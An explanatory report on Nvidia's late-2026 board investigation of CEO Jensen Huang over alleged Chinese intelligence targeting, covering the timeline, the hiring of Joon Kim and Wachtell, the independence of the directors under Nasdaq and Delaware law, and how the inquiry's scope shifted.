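# Nvidia's Board Investigation of Jensen Huang: The Independent Committee, Joon H. Kim and Wachtell Lipton

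## What led Nvidia's board to investigate its chief executive

On November 8, 2026, the board of Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI processors, opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive. Two days later, the board's independent members announced that they had hired Joon H. Kim, a former federal prosecutor, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to conduct it. The reports concerned Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to him and whom US officials reportedly regard as a spy for Beijing. China rejects the claim. The investigation was still open on December 6.

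### Nvidia and export controls

Huang founded Nvidia in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem, and at 63 he was still running it when the story broke. The company began with graphics chips for video games. The same kind of chip turned out to suit the arithmetic behind machine learning, and when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Nvidia already had the hardware that AI developers needed. The company was worth $420 billion in late 2022 and $4.5 trillion on November 6, 2026, according to Reuters in AsiaOne's *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Few chief executives are so closely identified with their companies. When the scandal broke, Nvidia's shares had already given up their gains for the year on doubts about how long the AI boom could last, as Reuters noted in The Korea Times' *Nvidia probes whether CEO Huang was target of foreign spying* (2026).

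US export controls forbid Nvidia from selling certain chips to certain countries and buyers, or require it to get a license first. Since 2022, Washington has applied these controls to advanced AI chips bound for China. Its reasoning is that a processor that trains a commercial chatbot can serve an army or an intelligence service just as well. The rules depend on how powerful the chip is, who buys it and where it ends up, so a seller has to know its customers. A chip sold lawfully to a data center in Southeast Asia can still reach China if someone there ships it onward.

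Huang also had some influence over the policy. In January 2026 he persuaded President Donald Trump to clear the way for sales of advanced chips to China, with the US government taking 25% of the profits, according to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). He had advised Trump on AI, and in September he was a guest at the state dinner Trump gave for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. A foreign intelligence service with a source close to Huang might therefore hope to learn about US trade policy as well as about chips. The press reports do not establish whether any service did.

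### Megaspeed and Alice Huang

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that runs data centers and sells computing from them. Reuters found that its website described it as an Nvidia Cloud Partner for the Asia-Pacific region and offered two of Nvidia's high-end systems, the GB200 NVL72 and the HGX H100. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed on suspicion that it helped Beijing gain access to chips barred from export to China. This export-control question is separate from any contact Huang had with the company.

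Alice Huang is a Chinese citizen and was a senior executive at Megaspeed. It is unclear whether she still worked there by November. ABC News called Megaspeed her employer on October 31, while Reuters described her as a former executive and could not verify her current status. She did not reply to ABC News, and Reuters could not locate her.

The central allegation against a Megaspeed executive comes from US intelligence officials, as reported by The New York Times. According to ABC News's summary of the paper's first article, the officials had determined that the executive, who had developed a "close relationship" with Huang, was funneling information to officials in Beijing. Other outlets restated this with varying certainty. On November 6 Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Key Republicans seek briefing from Nvidia CEO over Chinese spy allegations* (2026), described it as a report that US authorities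 were investigating her. Three days later, after a second Times article, Reuters wrote that the authorities had investigated her and concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. An intelligence asset is someone who supplies an intelligence service with information or access, and need not be on its staff.

These summaries are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they all rely on the same newspaper. Reuters said it could not independently verify the Times's claims. US officials reportedly reached a conclusion about Alice Huang, but the coverage does not include the evidence they relied on. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, called the reports "baseless and purely slanderous smears against China" at a briefing on October 30.

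### From the first report to the hiring of Kim

The first Times article appeared on Thursday, October 29. It included the allegation about Alice Huang and a claim that Trump had heard the intelligence findings in a briefing and taken no action.

An Nvidia spokesperson told ABC News that Jensen Huang "talks with thousands of customer executives every year" and that his interactions with Alice Huang were "not unusual or unexpected." The spokesperson added that the company was confident the US government would tell Nvidia if it believed anyone was a threat to American industry.

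Three Republican House committee chairmen took the report more seriously. In a letter dated November 4, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the CCP, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence asked Huang for a closed-door briefing on November 18 about his interactions with Alice Huang and Nvidia's protections against espionage. He had until November 11 to accept or offer another date, according to the select committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on the letter but told Reuters that cloud customers in Asia receive ordinary business information and no sensitive trade secrets.

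In its second article, published on Friday, November 6, the Times reported that Trump administration officials had shared a memo the previous spring showing that the businesswoman was working for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency (Gooding, 2026, *Nvidia investigates Chinese Spy Claims after CEO Jensen Huang admits affair*, Newsweek). By then, US officials were also describing the relationship as romantic, according to Moon (2026), in *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*.

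As a written document, the memo is harder to dismiss than an unnamed official's recollection, although it still records only what its writers believed. If the date is right, people in government held this view of Alice Huang for months before Nvidia expressed its confidence that the government would warn it. The published reports do not show whether the government never warned Nvidia or whether it did and the company left the warning out of its October statement.

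Two days after that article, Nvidia published a short statement from its board and an email from Huang to staff. The board announced that a committee of independent directors, with outside counsel, would oversee an independent investigation, and said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been harmed. In the email, posted as *A Message to Our Company*, Huang wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife, took full responsibility, and had fallen short of what he owed to colleagues, the board and shareholders. On national security, he supported the investigation and promised to cooperate fully.

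In his email, Huang admitted infidelity but did not name the woman. Press accounts, including *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) on the technology news site The Next Web, treat the message as an admission of an affair with Alice Huang. The timing makes any other reading difficult. The email does not mention Megaspeed, chips, or information passing to anyone. A spokesperson told Newsweek the same day that Jensen Huang was committed to leading Nvidia "without interruption."

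On Tuesday, November 10, NVIDIA published a one-sentence statement from the independent members of its board. They had retained Kim, a former acting US Attorney for the Southern District of New York (the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan), and Wachtell to conduct the investigation that the board had announced on Sunday. They did not name the directors on the committee, list the questions Kim was to answer or set a date for a report. *Wachtell, Nvidia's pick for Huang probe, built reputation in boardroom battles* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, dates the announcement of the hirings to Monday, November 9. The statement is dated November 10, and Stanciuc, writing that evening, also gives Tuesday.

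Later that day Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had received a national security warning about the affair (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). His department administers the export controls on chips and had cleared sales of advanced AI chips in May. Axios presented this as its own reporting, so it lends some support from outside the Times to the claim that the government knew of the relationship and was worried about it. It does little to show whether the worry was justified.

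### Why management does not investigate the chief executive

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them, while management (the chief executive and the executives below) runs the business day to day. Huang belongs to both groups, having sat on Nvidia's board since 1993, so the full board cannot investigate him without some arrangement that excludes him from its deliberations.

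The usual arrangement starts with independent directors, who are board members with no executive role and no tie to the company or its managers that would compromise their judgment. Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, rules out certain ties, such as recent employment at the company, and otherwise lets the board decide whether a director qualifies. A director who has worked alongside the chief executive for decades can still qualify.

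A board committee is a group of directors given a particular job and some of the full board's power. Most large companies have standing committees for audit and executive pay. A board can also create a committee for a single problem, which can meet without the other directors and take advice from its own lawyers. Nvidia's investigation committee consists of independent directors and oversees the investigation announced on November 8.

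The committee members are part-time directors who will not read thousands of emails themselves, so they need an outside law firm. The firms that large companies keep on call for contracts, patents and lawsuits ordinarily take instructions from management and hope for more work from it, so it matters that the independent directors hired this one. According to Stanciuc, a spokesman had told the Times that Huang would take no part in choosing the firm.

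If Nvidia's own legal and compliance staff ran the investigation, they would be investigating the man they work for. They know the company, its customers and its files far better than any newcomer, but he has a say in their pay and promotion and will probably still be there when the investigation is over. They would have to decide which of his messages to read and how hard to press him in an interview. Even an honest employee in that position has reasons to stop early, and an outsider has no good way of telling whether the employee did.

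Some managers may also be witnesses. If Megaspeed did send chips where they should not have gone, the conduct of the Nvidia employees who approved the sales and checked the customer would come into question along with Huang's. On November 12 the three House chairmen wrote again, this time also asking Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel (its chief in-house lawyer), to appear, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). The request is not an accusation, but a lawyer whom Congress wants to question about a matter is badly placed to lead the company's own inquiry into it.

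Nvidia's public statements support the same conclusion. In October the company described Huang's contact with Alice Huang as part of a chief executive's job. If the press has read his email correctly, the board had reason to know ten days after that first Times article that this description was badly incomplete. The people who drafted the October statement may have known nothing of the affair and relied on what Huang told them, or they may have known and judged it private. In either case, Huang or people who answered to him decided how much the company said about him.

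Management remains involved in an investigation even when the board hires outside counsel. Managers hold the emails, travel records and sales files, and the lawyers must interview their staff. If the chief executive stays in office, as Nvidia first intended, those employees still report to him while they answer questions about him.

### Events from October 29 to December 6, 2026

That first plan lasted only a few days. YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that the board had accepted Huang's resignation, and the House chairmen's second request already described him as the former chief executive. On November 18 another House chairman, Brett Guthrie, addressed his questions to Colette Kress as interim chief executive, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia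 and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*. A week later Huang was chief executive again, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 29 | The New York Times reports US intelligence officials' findings about Alice Huang |
| October 30 | China's Foreign Ministry rejects the report |
| October 31 | ABC News publishes Nvidia's reply that the contacts were normal customer business |
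| November 4 | Three House chairmen write to Huang to ask for a closed-door briefing |
| November 6 | The Times reports on a government memo linking Alice Huang to China's Ministry of State Security |
| November 8 | Nvidia's board announces an independent investigation |
| November 8 | Huang admits to employees that he was unfaithful to his wife |
| November 10 | The independent directors announce that they have retained Kim and Wachtell |
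| November 10 | Axios reports that the Commerce Department had received a warning about the affair |
| By November 12 | Huang resigns as chief executive |
| November 12 | The three House chairmen send a second request, which also covers Nvidia's general counsel |
| November 18 | Guthrie asks Kress, the interim chief executive, for a briefing on Megaspeed |
| By November 25 | Huang returns as president and chief executive |
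| December 4 | Nvidia notifies the US securities regulator that its quarterly report will be late |
| December 6 | The investigation remains open |

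## Choosing the directors who oversee the investigation

### What Nvidia has disclosed about the committee

The only fact Nvidia has published about the investigation committee's members is that they are all independent directors, which it repeated on November 23. By December 6 the company had not published the members' names, their number, the chair's name or the board resolution that created the committee. Such a resolution normally records who serves, what the committee may examine and whether it can act without the full board's approval.

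On November 13, YAC News pointed out that Nvidia had not even disclosed whether Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, was one of the directors overseeing Kim. Securities rules require a company to name the members of its standing audit, pay and nominating committees in its annual proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before they vote on directors. Those rules do not cover temporary committees, so Nvidia can lawfully withhold the names.

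The committee's size is unclear. On November 10, NVIDIA said the board's independent members had hired Kim. By November 23, it was saying that the committee had retained counsel. Both descriptions would be accurate if every independent director sits on the committee. If only three or four do, either the larger group chose the committee's lawyer or one of the announcements was loosely worded. The size matters because only a smaller committee can leave out the independent directors closest to Huang.

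The only report about who leads the investigation came before the hiring. According to Stanciuc, unnamed people familiar with the inquiry told the Financial Times that Stephen Neal, the lead independent director, would probably run it. No later report confirms this. The board then made Jones its chair. Nvidia's governance policies require the independent directors to designate a lead director when the board has no chair, so Neal's position may have changed too.

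### The ten directors who could serve

Shareholders can at least work out who was eligible. NVIDIA's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), the proxy statement for the June election, lists nine independent directors. A tenth, Suzanne Nora Johnson, joined on July 13, as NVIDIA (2026) had announced in May. In the table, "nominating" means the nominating and corporate governance committee. The share counts are as of March 23 and include shares that directors control through trusts and foundations.

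| Director | On the board since | Committees | Shares | Background and known ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | Audit, compensation | 30.6 million | Former managing director of Sutter Hill Ventures, an early Nvidia investor |
| Harvey Jones | 1993 | Audit, nominating | 7.0 million | Former head of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software; Nvidia's chair since November |
| Mark Stevens | 1993 to 2006, and again since 2008 | Compensation, nominating | 34.1 million | Former managing partner of Sequoia Capital, an early Nvidia investor |
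| Brooke Seawell | 1997 | Audit (chair) | 2.5 million | Former finance chief of Synopsys |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | Compensation (chair) | 369,000 | Former chief executive of Pepsi-Cola North America |
| Stephen Neal | 2019 | Nominating (chair) | 185,000 | Former chief executive of the law firm Cooley, and still its senior counsel |
| John Dabiri | 2020 | Compensation, nominating | 15,000 | Engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) |
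| Aarti Shah | 2020 | Audit, compensation | 26,000 | Former Eli Lilly executive; her son works at Nvidia |
| Melissa Lora | 2023 | Audit, nominating | 1,800 | Former president of Taco Bell International |
| Suzanne Nora Johnson | July 2026 | Audit (expected) | Not listed | Former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs |

The New York Times put the board's combined service at 161 years, a figure that Stanciuc relayed. The start years in the proxy statement produce the same total if one leaves out Huang, counts both of Stevens's periods on the board and treats Nora Johnson's service as zero. Coxe, Jones, Stevens and Seawell account for 126 of those years, and the other six directors average less than six. The total is therefore a poor guide to the committee's length of service. Coxe, Jones and Seawell would bring 95 years to it, while Neal, Lora and Nora Johnson would bring ten.

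The directors' shareholdings divide the board along the same line. Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia's Board Made Billions While Overseeing the Company* (2026) attributes their windfalls to unusually long tenures and the surge in Nvidia's stock. Nvidia's market value of $4.5 trillion on November 6 equals roughly $186 a share. At that price, if the directors had kept their March holdings, Stevens had about $6.3 billion in Nvidia stock, Coxe $5.7 billion, Jones $1.3 billion and Seawell $470 million, while Neal had about $34 million. A director who served all of the last fiscal year earned about $364,000 in cash and stock.

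The four longest-serving directors also have old ties to one another. Sequoia and Sutter Hill led a $2 million investment in Nvidia in 1993, according to Stanciuc, and Stevens and Coxe joined the board as investors from those firms. Jones led Synopsys from 1987 to 1998, as chief executive and then executive chairman. Seawell was its finance chief for six of those years and joined Nvidia's board in 1997, the year he left Synopsys. None of this is improper, and investors who back a start-up usually get a board seat. But a committee member may have to disagree with fellow directors as well as the chief executive, and that is harder among people who have worked together since the early 1990s.

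Neal's difficulty is different. He has known Nvidia's board for only seven years, and his career is the most relevant of any director's. According to the proxy statement, he has advised special committees and helped clients manage internal and government investigations. He gained much of that experience at Cooley, which he joined in 1995 and ran from 2001 to 2008. YAC News reports that Cooley incorporated Nvidia in 1993 and that Teter, the general counsel whom the House chairmen want to question, was a partner there for 20 years. If Kim needs to examine how Nvidia's lawyers vetted Megaspeed, or what they knew when the company defended Huang in October, Neal would be overseeing the questioning of Teter, a former partner at the firm Neal once led.

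Membership of the nominating committee presents a further problem. The committee's duties include trade compliance and the company's procedures for compliance investigations. Neal, Dabiri, Jones, Lora and Stevens sat on it as of June, although Dabiri and Lora had joined only within the past year. If the investigation reaches Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, any of those five would be reviewing an area they were supposed to supervise. The full board also oversees regulatory risk, so the problem extends to some extent to the other long-standing directors. It applies least to Nora Johnson, who arrived in July.

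Shareholders re-elected all the nominees in June for another year. Neal received the most votes against, 2.23 billion, and Huang received the most in favor, 16.65 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board*. The votes against Neal were roughly 13% of those cast. Investors who dislike a company's governance rules often vote against whoever chairs the nominating committee, so the result is weak evidence of what shareholders think of Neal personally.

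### Nasdaq's definition of independence

All ten count as independent under Nasdaq's rules. How much that means depends partly on how a board decides who qualifies.

The board starts with a list of facts that rule a director out, whatever the board thinks of the person. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) calls these bright-line disqualifiers. Cooley (2024), a guide to listing standards from the firm Neal used to run, gives the best-known example, which is having worked for the company in the last three years. A director is also disqualified if the company paid him or her more than $120,000, excluding board fees, in any twelve months of that period, or if a close relative is one of the company's executive officers.

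A director also fails the independence test if he or she is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of a firm that does substantial business with the company. The test is whether payments between the two, in the current year or any of the past three, exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater.

Even if a director has none of the listed relationships, the board must still find that no other relationship would interfere with his or her judgment. The SEC (2008), the US securities regulator, stated explicitly that a director who received less than the $120,000 limit still needs an affirmative finding from the board. Members of the audit and compensation committees face stricter rules, and an audit committee member cannot accept any consulting or advisory fee from the company.

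Jones passes Nasdaq's independence test. His biography in the proxy statement lists no job at Nvidia, and his board fees do not count against him. Neither length of service nor share ownership is on the list of disqualifying facts, and Nasdaq's view is that owning shares does not by itself prevent a finding of independence. The board put him on the audit committee, so it also considered him independent under the stricter rules for that committee.

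Neal also passes, and Cooley's long history with Nvidia hardly affects the result. He is senior counsel at Cooley, but even if he were a partner, Nvidia would have to pay the firm more than $50 million a year to exceed the 5% limit, because Cooley's annual revenue is above $1 billion. The proxy statement lists no dealings with Cooley among the related-party transactions Nvidia had to disclose.

Nvidia paid Shah's son about $265,000 in the last fiscal year, more than twice the $120,000 limit. The rule exempts a relative's pay if the relative is an employee but not an executive officer, which is true of her son. According to the proxy statement, they do not share a household and she had no part in setting his pay. That exemption left the board free to use its own judgment about the relationship, and it found her independent.

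Nasdaq's definition of an independent director works reasonably well for its purpose, which is to keep a company's employees and paid advisers from dominating its board. It is much less useful for choosing an investigation committee. Every non-executive director at Nvidia meets it, so it cannot help anyone pick three from the ten. It mostly covers money that passes between a director and the company, while the concern here is loyalty to Huang. The board also makes the final judgment, so the directors are vouching for one another's independence.

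### How Delaware courts judge independence

Nvidia has its headquarters in California, but its proxy statement identifies it as a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties to the company. Delaware judges assess independence separately for each matter, so a director may be independent for one decision but not another. They ask whether the director could decide the matter on its merits, given his or her relationship with the person whose interests are at stake.

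The issue usually comes up in a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, typically against its directors or officers. The board ordinarily controls the company's legal claims, so the shareholder must first give specific reasons to doubt that at least half the directors could judge the claim impartially.

The burden reverses if the board then hands the decision to a special litigation committee, a group of directors who investigate the claims and recommend whether the company should pursue them. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado*, a 1981 Delaware Supreme Court decision, the committee must prove that its members were independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for their conclusions. Even then, the judge may refuse to follow the recommendation.

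The Oracle derivative litigation of 2003 showed how heavy that burden can be. Shareholders of the software company had accused its founder, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling stock on inside information. Oracle formed a committee of two Stanford professors, Joseph Grundfest (law) and Hector Garcia-Molina (computer science), who had joined the board after the sales. After a long investigation, they wrote a report of more than a thousand pages recommending that Oracle drop the claims.

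Leo Strine, the judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, declined to end the case on the two professors' recommendation. Neither depended on the defendants for income. But one defendant, Michael Boskin, was a Stanford professor who had taught Grundfest. Another, Donald Lucas, was a Stanford graduate and generous donor, and Ellison had given the university millions and discussed giving much more. Strine reasoned that friendship, gratitude and loyalty to an institution can sway people as money does, and that two Stanford professors would find it hard to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of insider trading.

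Strine ruled against the committee because the professors had failed to remove reasonable doubt about their independence. He did not find that they had acted dishonestly. Oracle had paid for a long investigation but could not use it to end the lawsuit. The following year Strine ruled for the defendants on the evidence, so the committee's conclusion may well have been right.

Later decisions addressed when personal ties compromise a director's independence. In 2004, in a case about Martha Stewart's company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that moving in the founder's social circle did not disqualify a director when the shareholder had the burden of proof. In 2015, in a case about Sanchez Energy, it found that a friendship of about fifty years, combined with a job that the friend could influence, raised a reasonable doubt about a director's independence.

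A 2016 case, *Sandys v. Pincus*, is closer to Nvidia's situation. The court doubted that two venture capitalists on the board of the games company Zynga were independent of its founder, because they belonged to a network of investors and entrepreneurs who continued to do business together. The court also took into account that Zynga's board had not classed the two as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

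The comparison only partly fits Coxe. He too came to the board as a venture capitalist backing a founder, and the investment made him a billionaire. But he left Sutter Hill in 2020, Nvidia's board does class him as independent, and the proxy statement discloses no current business between him and Huang. A shareholder who had to prove that Coxe lacks independence would probably need more evidence than this. If Coxe had to prove his own independence, his 33 years on Huang's board and the size of his fortune would be much harder to explain away.

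Jones has a similar tenure and a smaller but still very large holding. Long service on the same board does not by itself establish a personal friendship, and the public record contains little about how close Jones and Huang are outside work. His position weakened on November 23, when he expressed "every confidence" in Huang as chair while the investigation was still open.

Neal is a better choice than either of them if Huang is the only subject. His service is short by Nvidia's standards, and he made his career and most of his money elsewhere. If Teter's conduct is also in question, Neal is a worse choice than a director with no connection to Cooley. A Delaware judge would want to know how well Neal and Teter knew each other at Cooley, which a board applying only Nasdaq's rule would have no reason to ask.

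Under the Oracle decision, unlike Nasdaq's rule, it could also matter whether Dabiri's university, Caltech, has received donations from Huang's family foundation. The foundation has donated $108.3 million in computing time to universities and research institutes, but the proxy statement does not name them. If Caltech is among them, Dabiri's position would somewhat resemble that of the Stanford professors. Nothing published suggests that it is, but the board could easily have checked before choosing him.

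Nvidia has not disclosed whether its investigation committee has any power over lawsuits, and an investigation can finish without a court ever applying these tests. They become important if the company later asks a judge to dismiss a derivative suit because its own directors have investigated the matter. The judge would then examine the board's November choice of committee members, and good work by Kim could not make up for a poor choice.

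### What Delaware changed in 2025

In March 2025 Delaware adopted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which brought its law closer to the stock exchanges' rules. Several well-known companies had moved their incorporation to other states or threatened to, partly because they thought Delaware's judges had become too ready to second-guess boards. The law offers protection from lawsuits over deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, if disinterested directors or shareholders approve the deals in a prescribed way.

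If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the exchange's definition of independence, the law requires courts to presume that the director is disinterested in a transaction to which he or she is not a party. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" that show a material interest or relationship. The law also narrows the definition of a controlling shareholder. Someone with less than a majority of the votes generally needs at least a third of them, together with managerial power, to qualify. Huang's 3.6% stake is far below that threshold, whatever his influence inside the company.

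Shareholders challenged SB 21 as soon as it passed. They argued that it took away powers that the state constitution reserves for the Court of Chancery, and that it unfairly applied to past events. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments and upheld the law in early 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*.

For Nvidia's directors, the effect depends on what a shareholder challenges. If someone sued over a new pay agreement between Nvidia and Huang, Jones and Coxe would begin with the presumption in their favor, because the board has already found them independent under Nasdaq's rules, and 33 years of shared service might not overcome it. SB 21 does not mention special litigation committees or the burden that *Zapata* placed on them, and it is unsettled whether the presumption would help their members. A cautious board would choose committee members who could satisfy Strine's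 approach in the Oracle case without the statute's help.

SB 21 also limits the internal records that a shareholder can demand, but it still allows requests for board and committee minutes and resolutions, and for directors' independence questionnaires. An Nvidia shareholder with a proper purpose could therefore ask for the resolution that created the investigation committee. The company could insist on confidentiality, so the committee members' names might reach a few investors and their lawyers without becoming public.

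### Long service and large holdings

Five of Nvidia's ten independent directors (Hudson, Seawell, Stevens, Jones and Coxe) have served for more than nine years. Britain's corporate governance code treats service beyond that point as a possible sign of lost independence. In Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026), Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor at Henley Business School in Britain, suggested a limit of eight years, after which directors "really become not independent anymore."

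The concern is more that directors trust Huang out of habit than that they are corrupt. A director who has watched a chief executive be right for thirty years, often when others doubted him, has good reason to trust him. That trust helps when the board is judging a new chip, but it gets in the way when the board has to judge the chief executive's account of his own conduct. If Nvidia's controls were weak or Huang had too much freedom, long-serving directors allowed it, so they also have their own past decisions to defend.

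In its proxy statement, Nvidia argues that longer-serving directors know the business and have seen it through different economic and competitive conditions. This is a fair argument for keeping some of them on the board, but a weaker one for putting them on the investigation committee, because Kim can interview Jones or Coxe about the company's history without reporting to them. The committee mainly needs the ability to judge evidence and the willingness to act on it, and a former finance or law firm executive can bring both after a few months on the board.

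The argument from share ownership is better. Directors with large holdings lose money when the company is badly run, as other shareholders do. They are also rich enough not to need the board seat, so threatening to remove them has little effect. Nvidia requires directors to own stock worth six times their annual cash retainer, a total of $510,000.

Jones owns roughly 2,500 times that amount, so his interests may no longer match those of an ordinary shareholder, who probably owns many other stocks. A 10% fall in Nvidia's price would cost him about $130 million and Stevens more than $600 million. Many investors regard Huang as essential to the company, so a finding that forced him out could easily cause a fall of that size. But a buried problem could do more damage if somebody outside the company found it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating Nvidia, the Associated Press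 reported, and so are members of Congress. A director with large holdings therefore has a reason to prefer a quiet ending unless he expects the truth to come out anyway, in which case he has a reason to want the investigation to find it.

The newer directors have less money at stake, but all ten directors voted on November 23 to reinstate Huang, before Kim had finished his work. The board also announced that it was satisfied with Huang's candor. Anyone who sits on the committee has therefore already taken a public position on whether Huang is honest, and would have to retract it if the evidence showed otherwise.

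Based on the published facts, Nora Johnson and Hudson look like the safest choices among the existing directors. Neither sat on the nominating committee as of June, and the proxy statement discloses no family or law firm tie for either. Hudson's 13 years on the board would still draw criticism.

The board could also recruit a new director, as Oracle did, and check for indirect ties more carefully than Oracle did. A new director would not have a past vote on Huang's reinstatement to defend. Semafor has reported that Nvidia may add or replace directors (Pritchard, 2026, *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up*).

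## What the investigation is meant to find out

An investigation's mandate sets out the questions it may answer, its powers and its duty to report. A narrow mandate limits what even a very good lawyer will examine. If the directors ask Kim only whether Huang passed on secrets, for example, Kim has no obvious reason to check how Nvidia's sales staff vetted a customer in Singapore. Nvidia has published neither the committee's founding resolution nor the engagement letter with Kim's firm, where the mandate would normally appear. Outsiders have to reconstruct it from the statements of November 8, 10 and 23 and from the December 4 notice in which Nvidia told the SEC why its quarterly report would be late.

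### How Nvidia's description of the investigation changed

The only reason NVIDIA's board gave for the investigation in its November 8 statement was "recent reporting" that Huang "has been the target of a foreign intelligence effort." The board did not mention Alice Huang, Megaspeed, export controls or the company's code of conduct. It said it had "no reason to believe" that company secrets or national security had been harmed, but promised that the inquiry would examine all available information. Presumably, then, Kim has to find out whether either was harmed. CNBC reported that the review would cover both, according to *Nvidia Board Retains Wachtell Lipton for Jensen Huang Inquiry* (Ward, 2026).

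In their November 10 statement, the independent directors called the investigation "thorough and independent" and otherwise referred back to Sunday's announcement. They named no new subject for it to examine.

Huang's resignation then put the investigation in doubt. YAC News pointed out that the filing disclosing his resignation did not mention the investigation, and Nvidia had not said whether the work would continue without him. On November 23, Nvidia announced his reinstatement and said the investigation "will proceed to conclusion." The company again described the subject of the investigation as a foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang.

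On November 23, the board said that it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident, on that basis, that reinstating Huang posed no national security risk. It did not repeat that it had no reason to believe anything had been compromised. The board's judgment was about future risk, and Huang could be a safe chief executive in 2027 even if secrets had leaked in 2025, so the question of what happened earlier remained open.

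The late-filing notice is much more specific. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) calls it the fullest account yet of the investigation. According to *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (Ortutay, 2026), Nvidia disclosed in the notice that it was examining whether Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive violated US laws or company policies, including the code of conduct and the conflict of interest policy. It was also examining whether his relationships with Nvidia employees violated company policy.

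The investigation also covers a former executive vice president, whom the press names as Ajay Puri. He ran Nvidia's worldwide field operations, which include sales, and announced his retirement in June. The question is whether he broke company policy through a relationship with a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer, a server maker that buys Nvidia's chips. Supermicro told Fortune that the executive the magazine identified did not manage its overall relationship with Nvidia or its purchases of Nvidia's processors (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia is probing its ex-sales chief*).

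Finally, Nvidia said it was looking for possible export control violations. It was re-evaluating "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" (quoted in Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*).

| Text | Issued by | Subjects it added |
|---|---|---|
| November 8 statement | The board | The foreign intelligence effort and, by implication, loss of company secrets or harm to national security |
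| November 10 statement | The independent directors | None |
| November 23 statement | The company | None, but it confirmed that the investigation would continue |
| December 4 notice | The company, over the signature of Colette Kress, its finance chief | Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, his relationships with Nvidia employees, Puri's conduct, and compliance with export controls |

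The difference between November and December has two possible explanations. The directors may have written a broad mandate at the start and announced it in a few vague sentences, or they may have begun with the spying allegation and added subjects as they came up. Puri's case fits the second explanation better, since Fortune reported on his relationship on November 20, two weeks before Nvidia disclosed that it was investigating. But someone had already reported him through Nvidia's internal hotline, so the committee could have learned of the matter without the press.

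### What remains undisclosed

Neither the three statements nor the published accounts of the notice give the period under investigation, which could decide what Kim finds. If he starts from the first contact between Jensen and Alice Huang, he will cover Megaspeed but may miss earlier sales to other customers. For the export question, it would be more natural to start in 2022, when the chip restrictions began. The notice shows that the problems are not all recent, because in it Nvidia withdrew its earlier assurance about its internal controls as of January 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (2026).

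It is also unclear who can widen the investigation. Ideally the committee could do so itself whenever Kim found something unexpected. If it needs the full board's approval, the other directors would have to exclude Huang from the vote, because he has been back on the board since November 23. The December notice does not help much, because it describes what "the company" is investigating, and Kress, who signed it, reports to Huang. She may only have passed on what the committee told her.

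Nvidia has set no public deadline for the investigation. This is defensible because a fixed date would give a reluctant witness an incentive to delay, but without any date, shareholders cannot tell whether the investigation is careful or stalled.

On November 8, the board promised only to "provide further updates as appropriate," so it can publish a full report, a paragraph or nothing. Some secrecy is reasonable while Kim is still interviewing people, since a detailed list of questions would help witnesses prepare their answers. But the board could disclose who controls the scope and whether shareholders will see a summary without helping witnesses prepare.

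### The "no reason to believe" sentence

YAC News objected that the board offered its reassurance on November 8, before it had hired anyone to find out whether the reassurance was true. Because the board had not yet investigated, the absence of evidence meant very little. The Times's first article, ten days earlier, had given the directors some reason for suspicion, and though they were free to doubt the article, they could not yet have disproved it.

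The national security part was especially hard to support. A company can check who opened its design files or received its product plans, but it normally cannot see the classified material that would show whether a foreign service had learned something useful about American policy. Huang told senators on December 3 that he had not disclosed the affair to the board, Ortutay reported, so the directors may have known of it for only a few days when they wrote the sentence.

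In the board's defense, the sentence describes what the directors knew that Sunday, and in its second half they promise to examine all available information. It doesn't prevent Kim from finding a leak. The directors also had to say something before the stock market opened, and silence about national security could have looked like an admission. Even with the reassurance, Nvidia's shares fell as much as 8.8% on Monday and closed down about 4.3%, according to *'Stay, with less'* (Lin, 2026).

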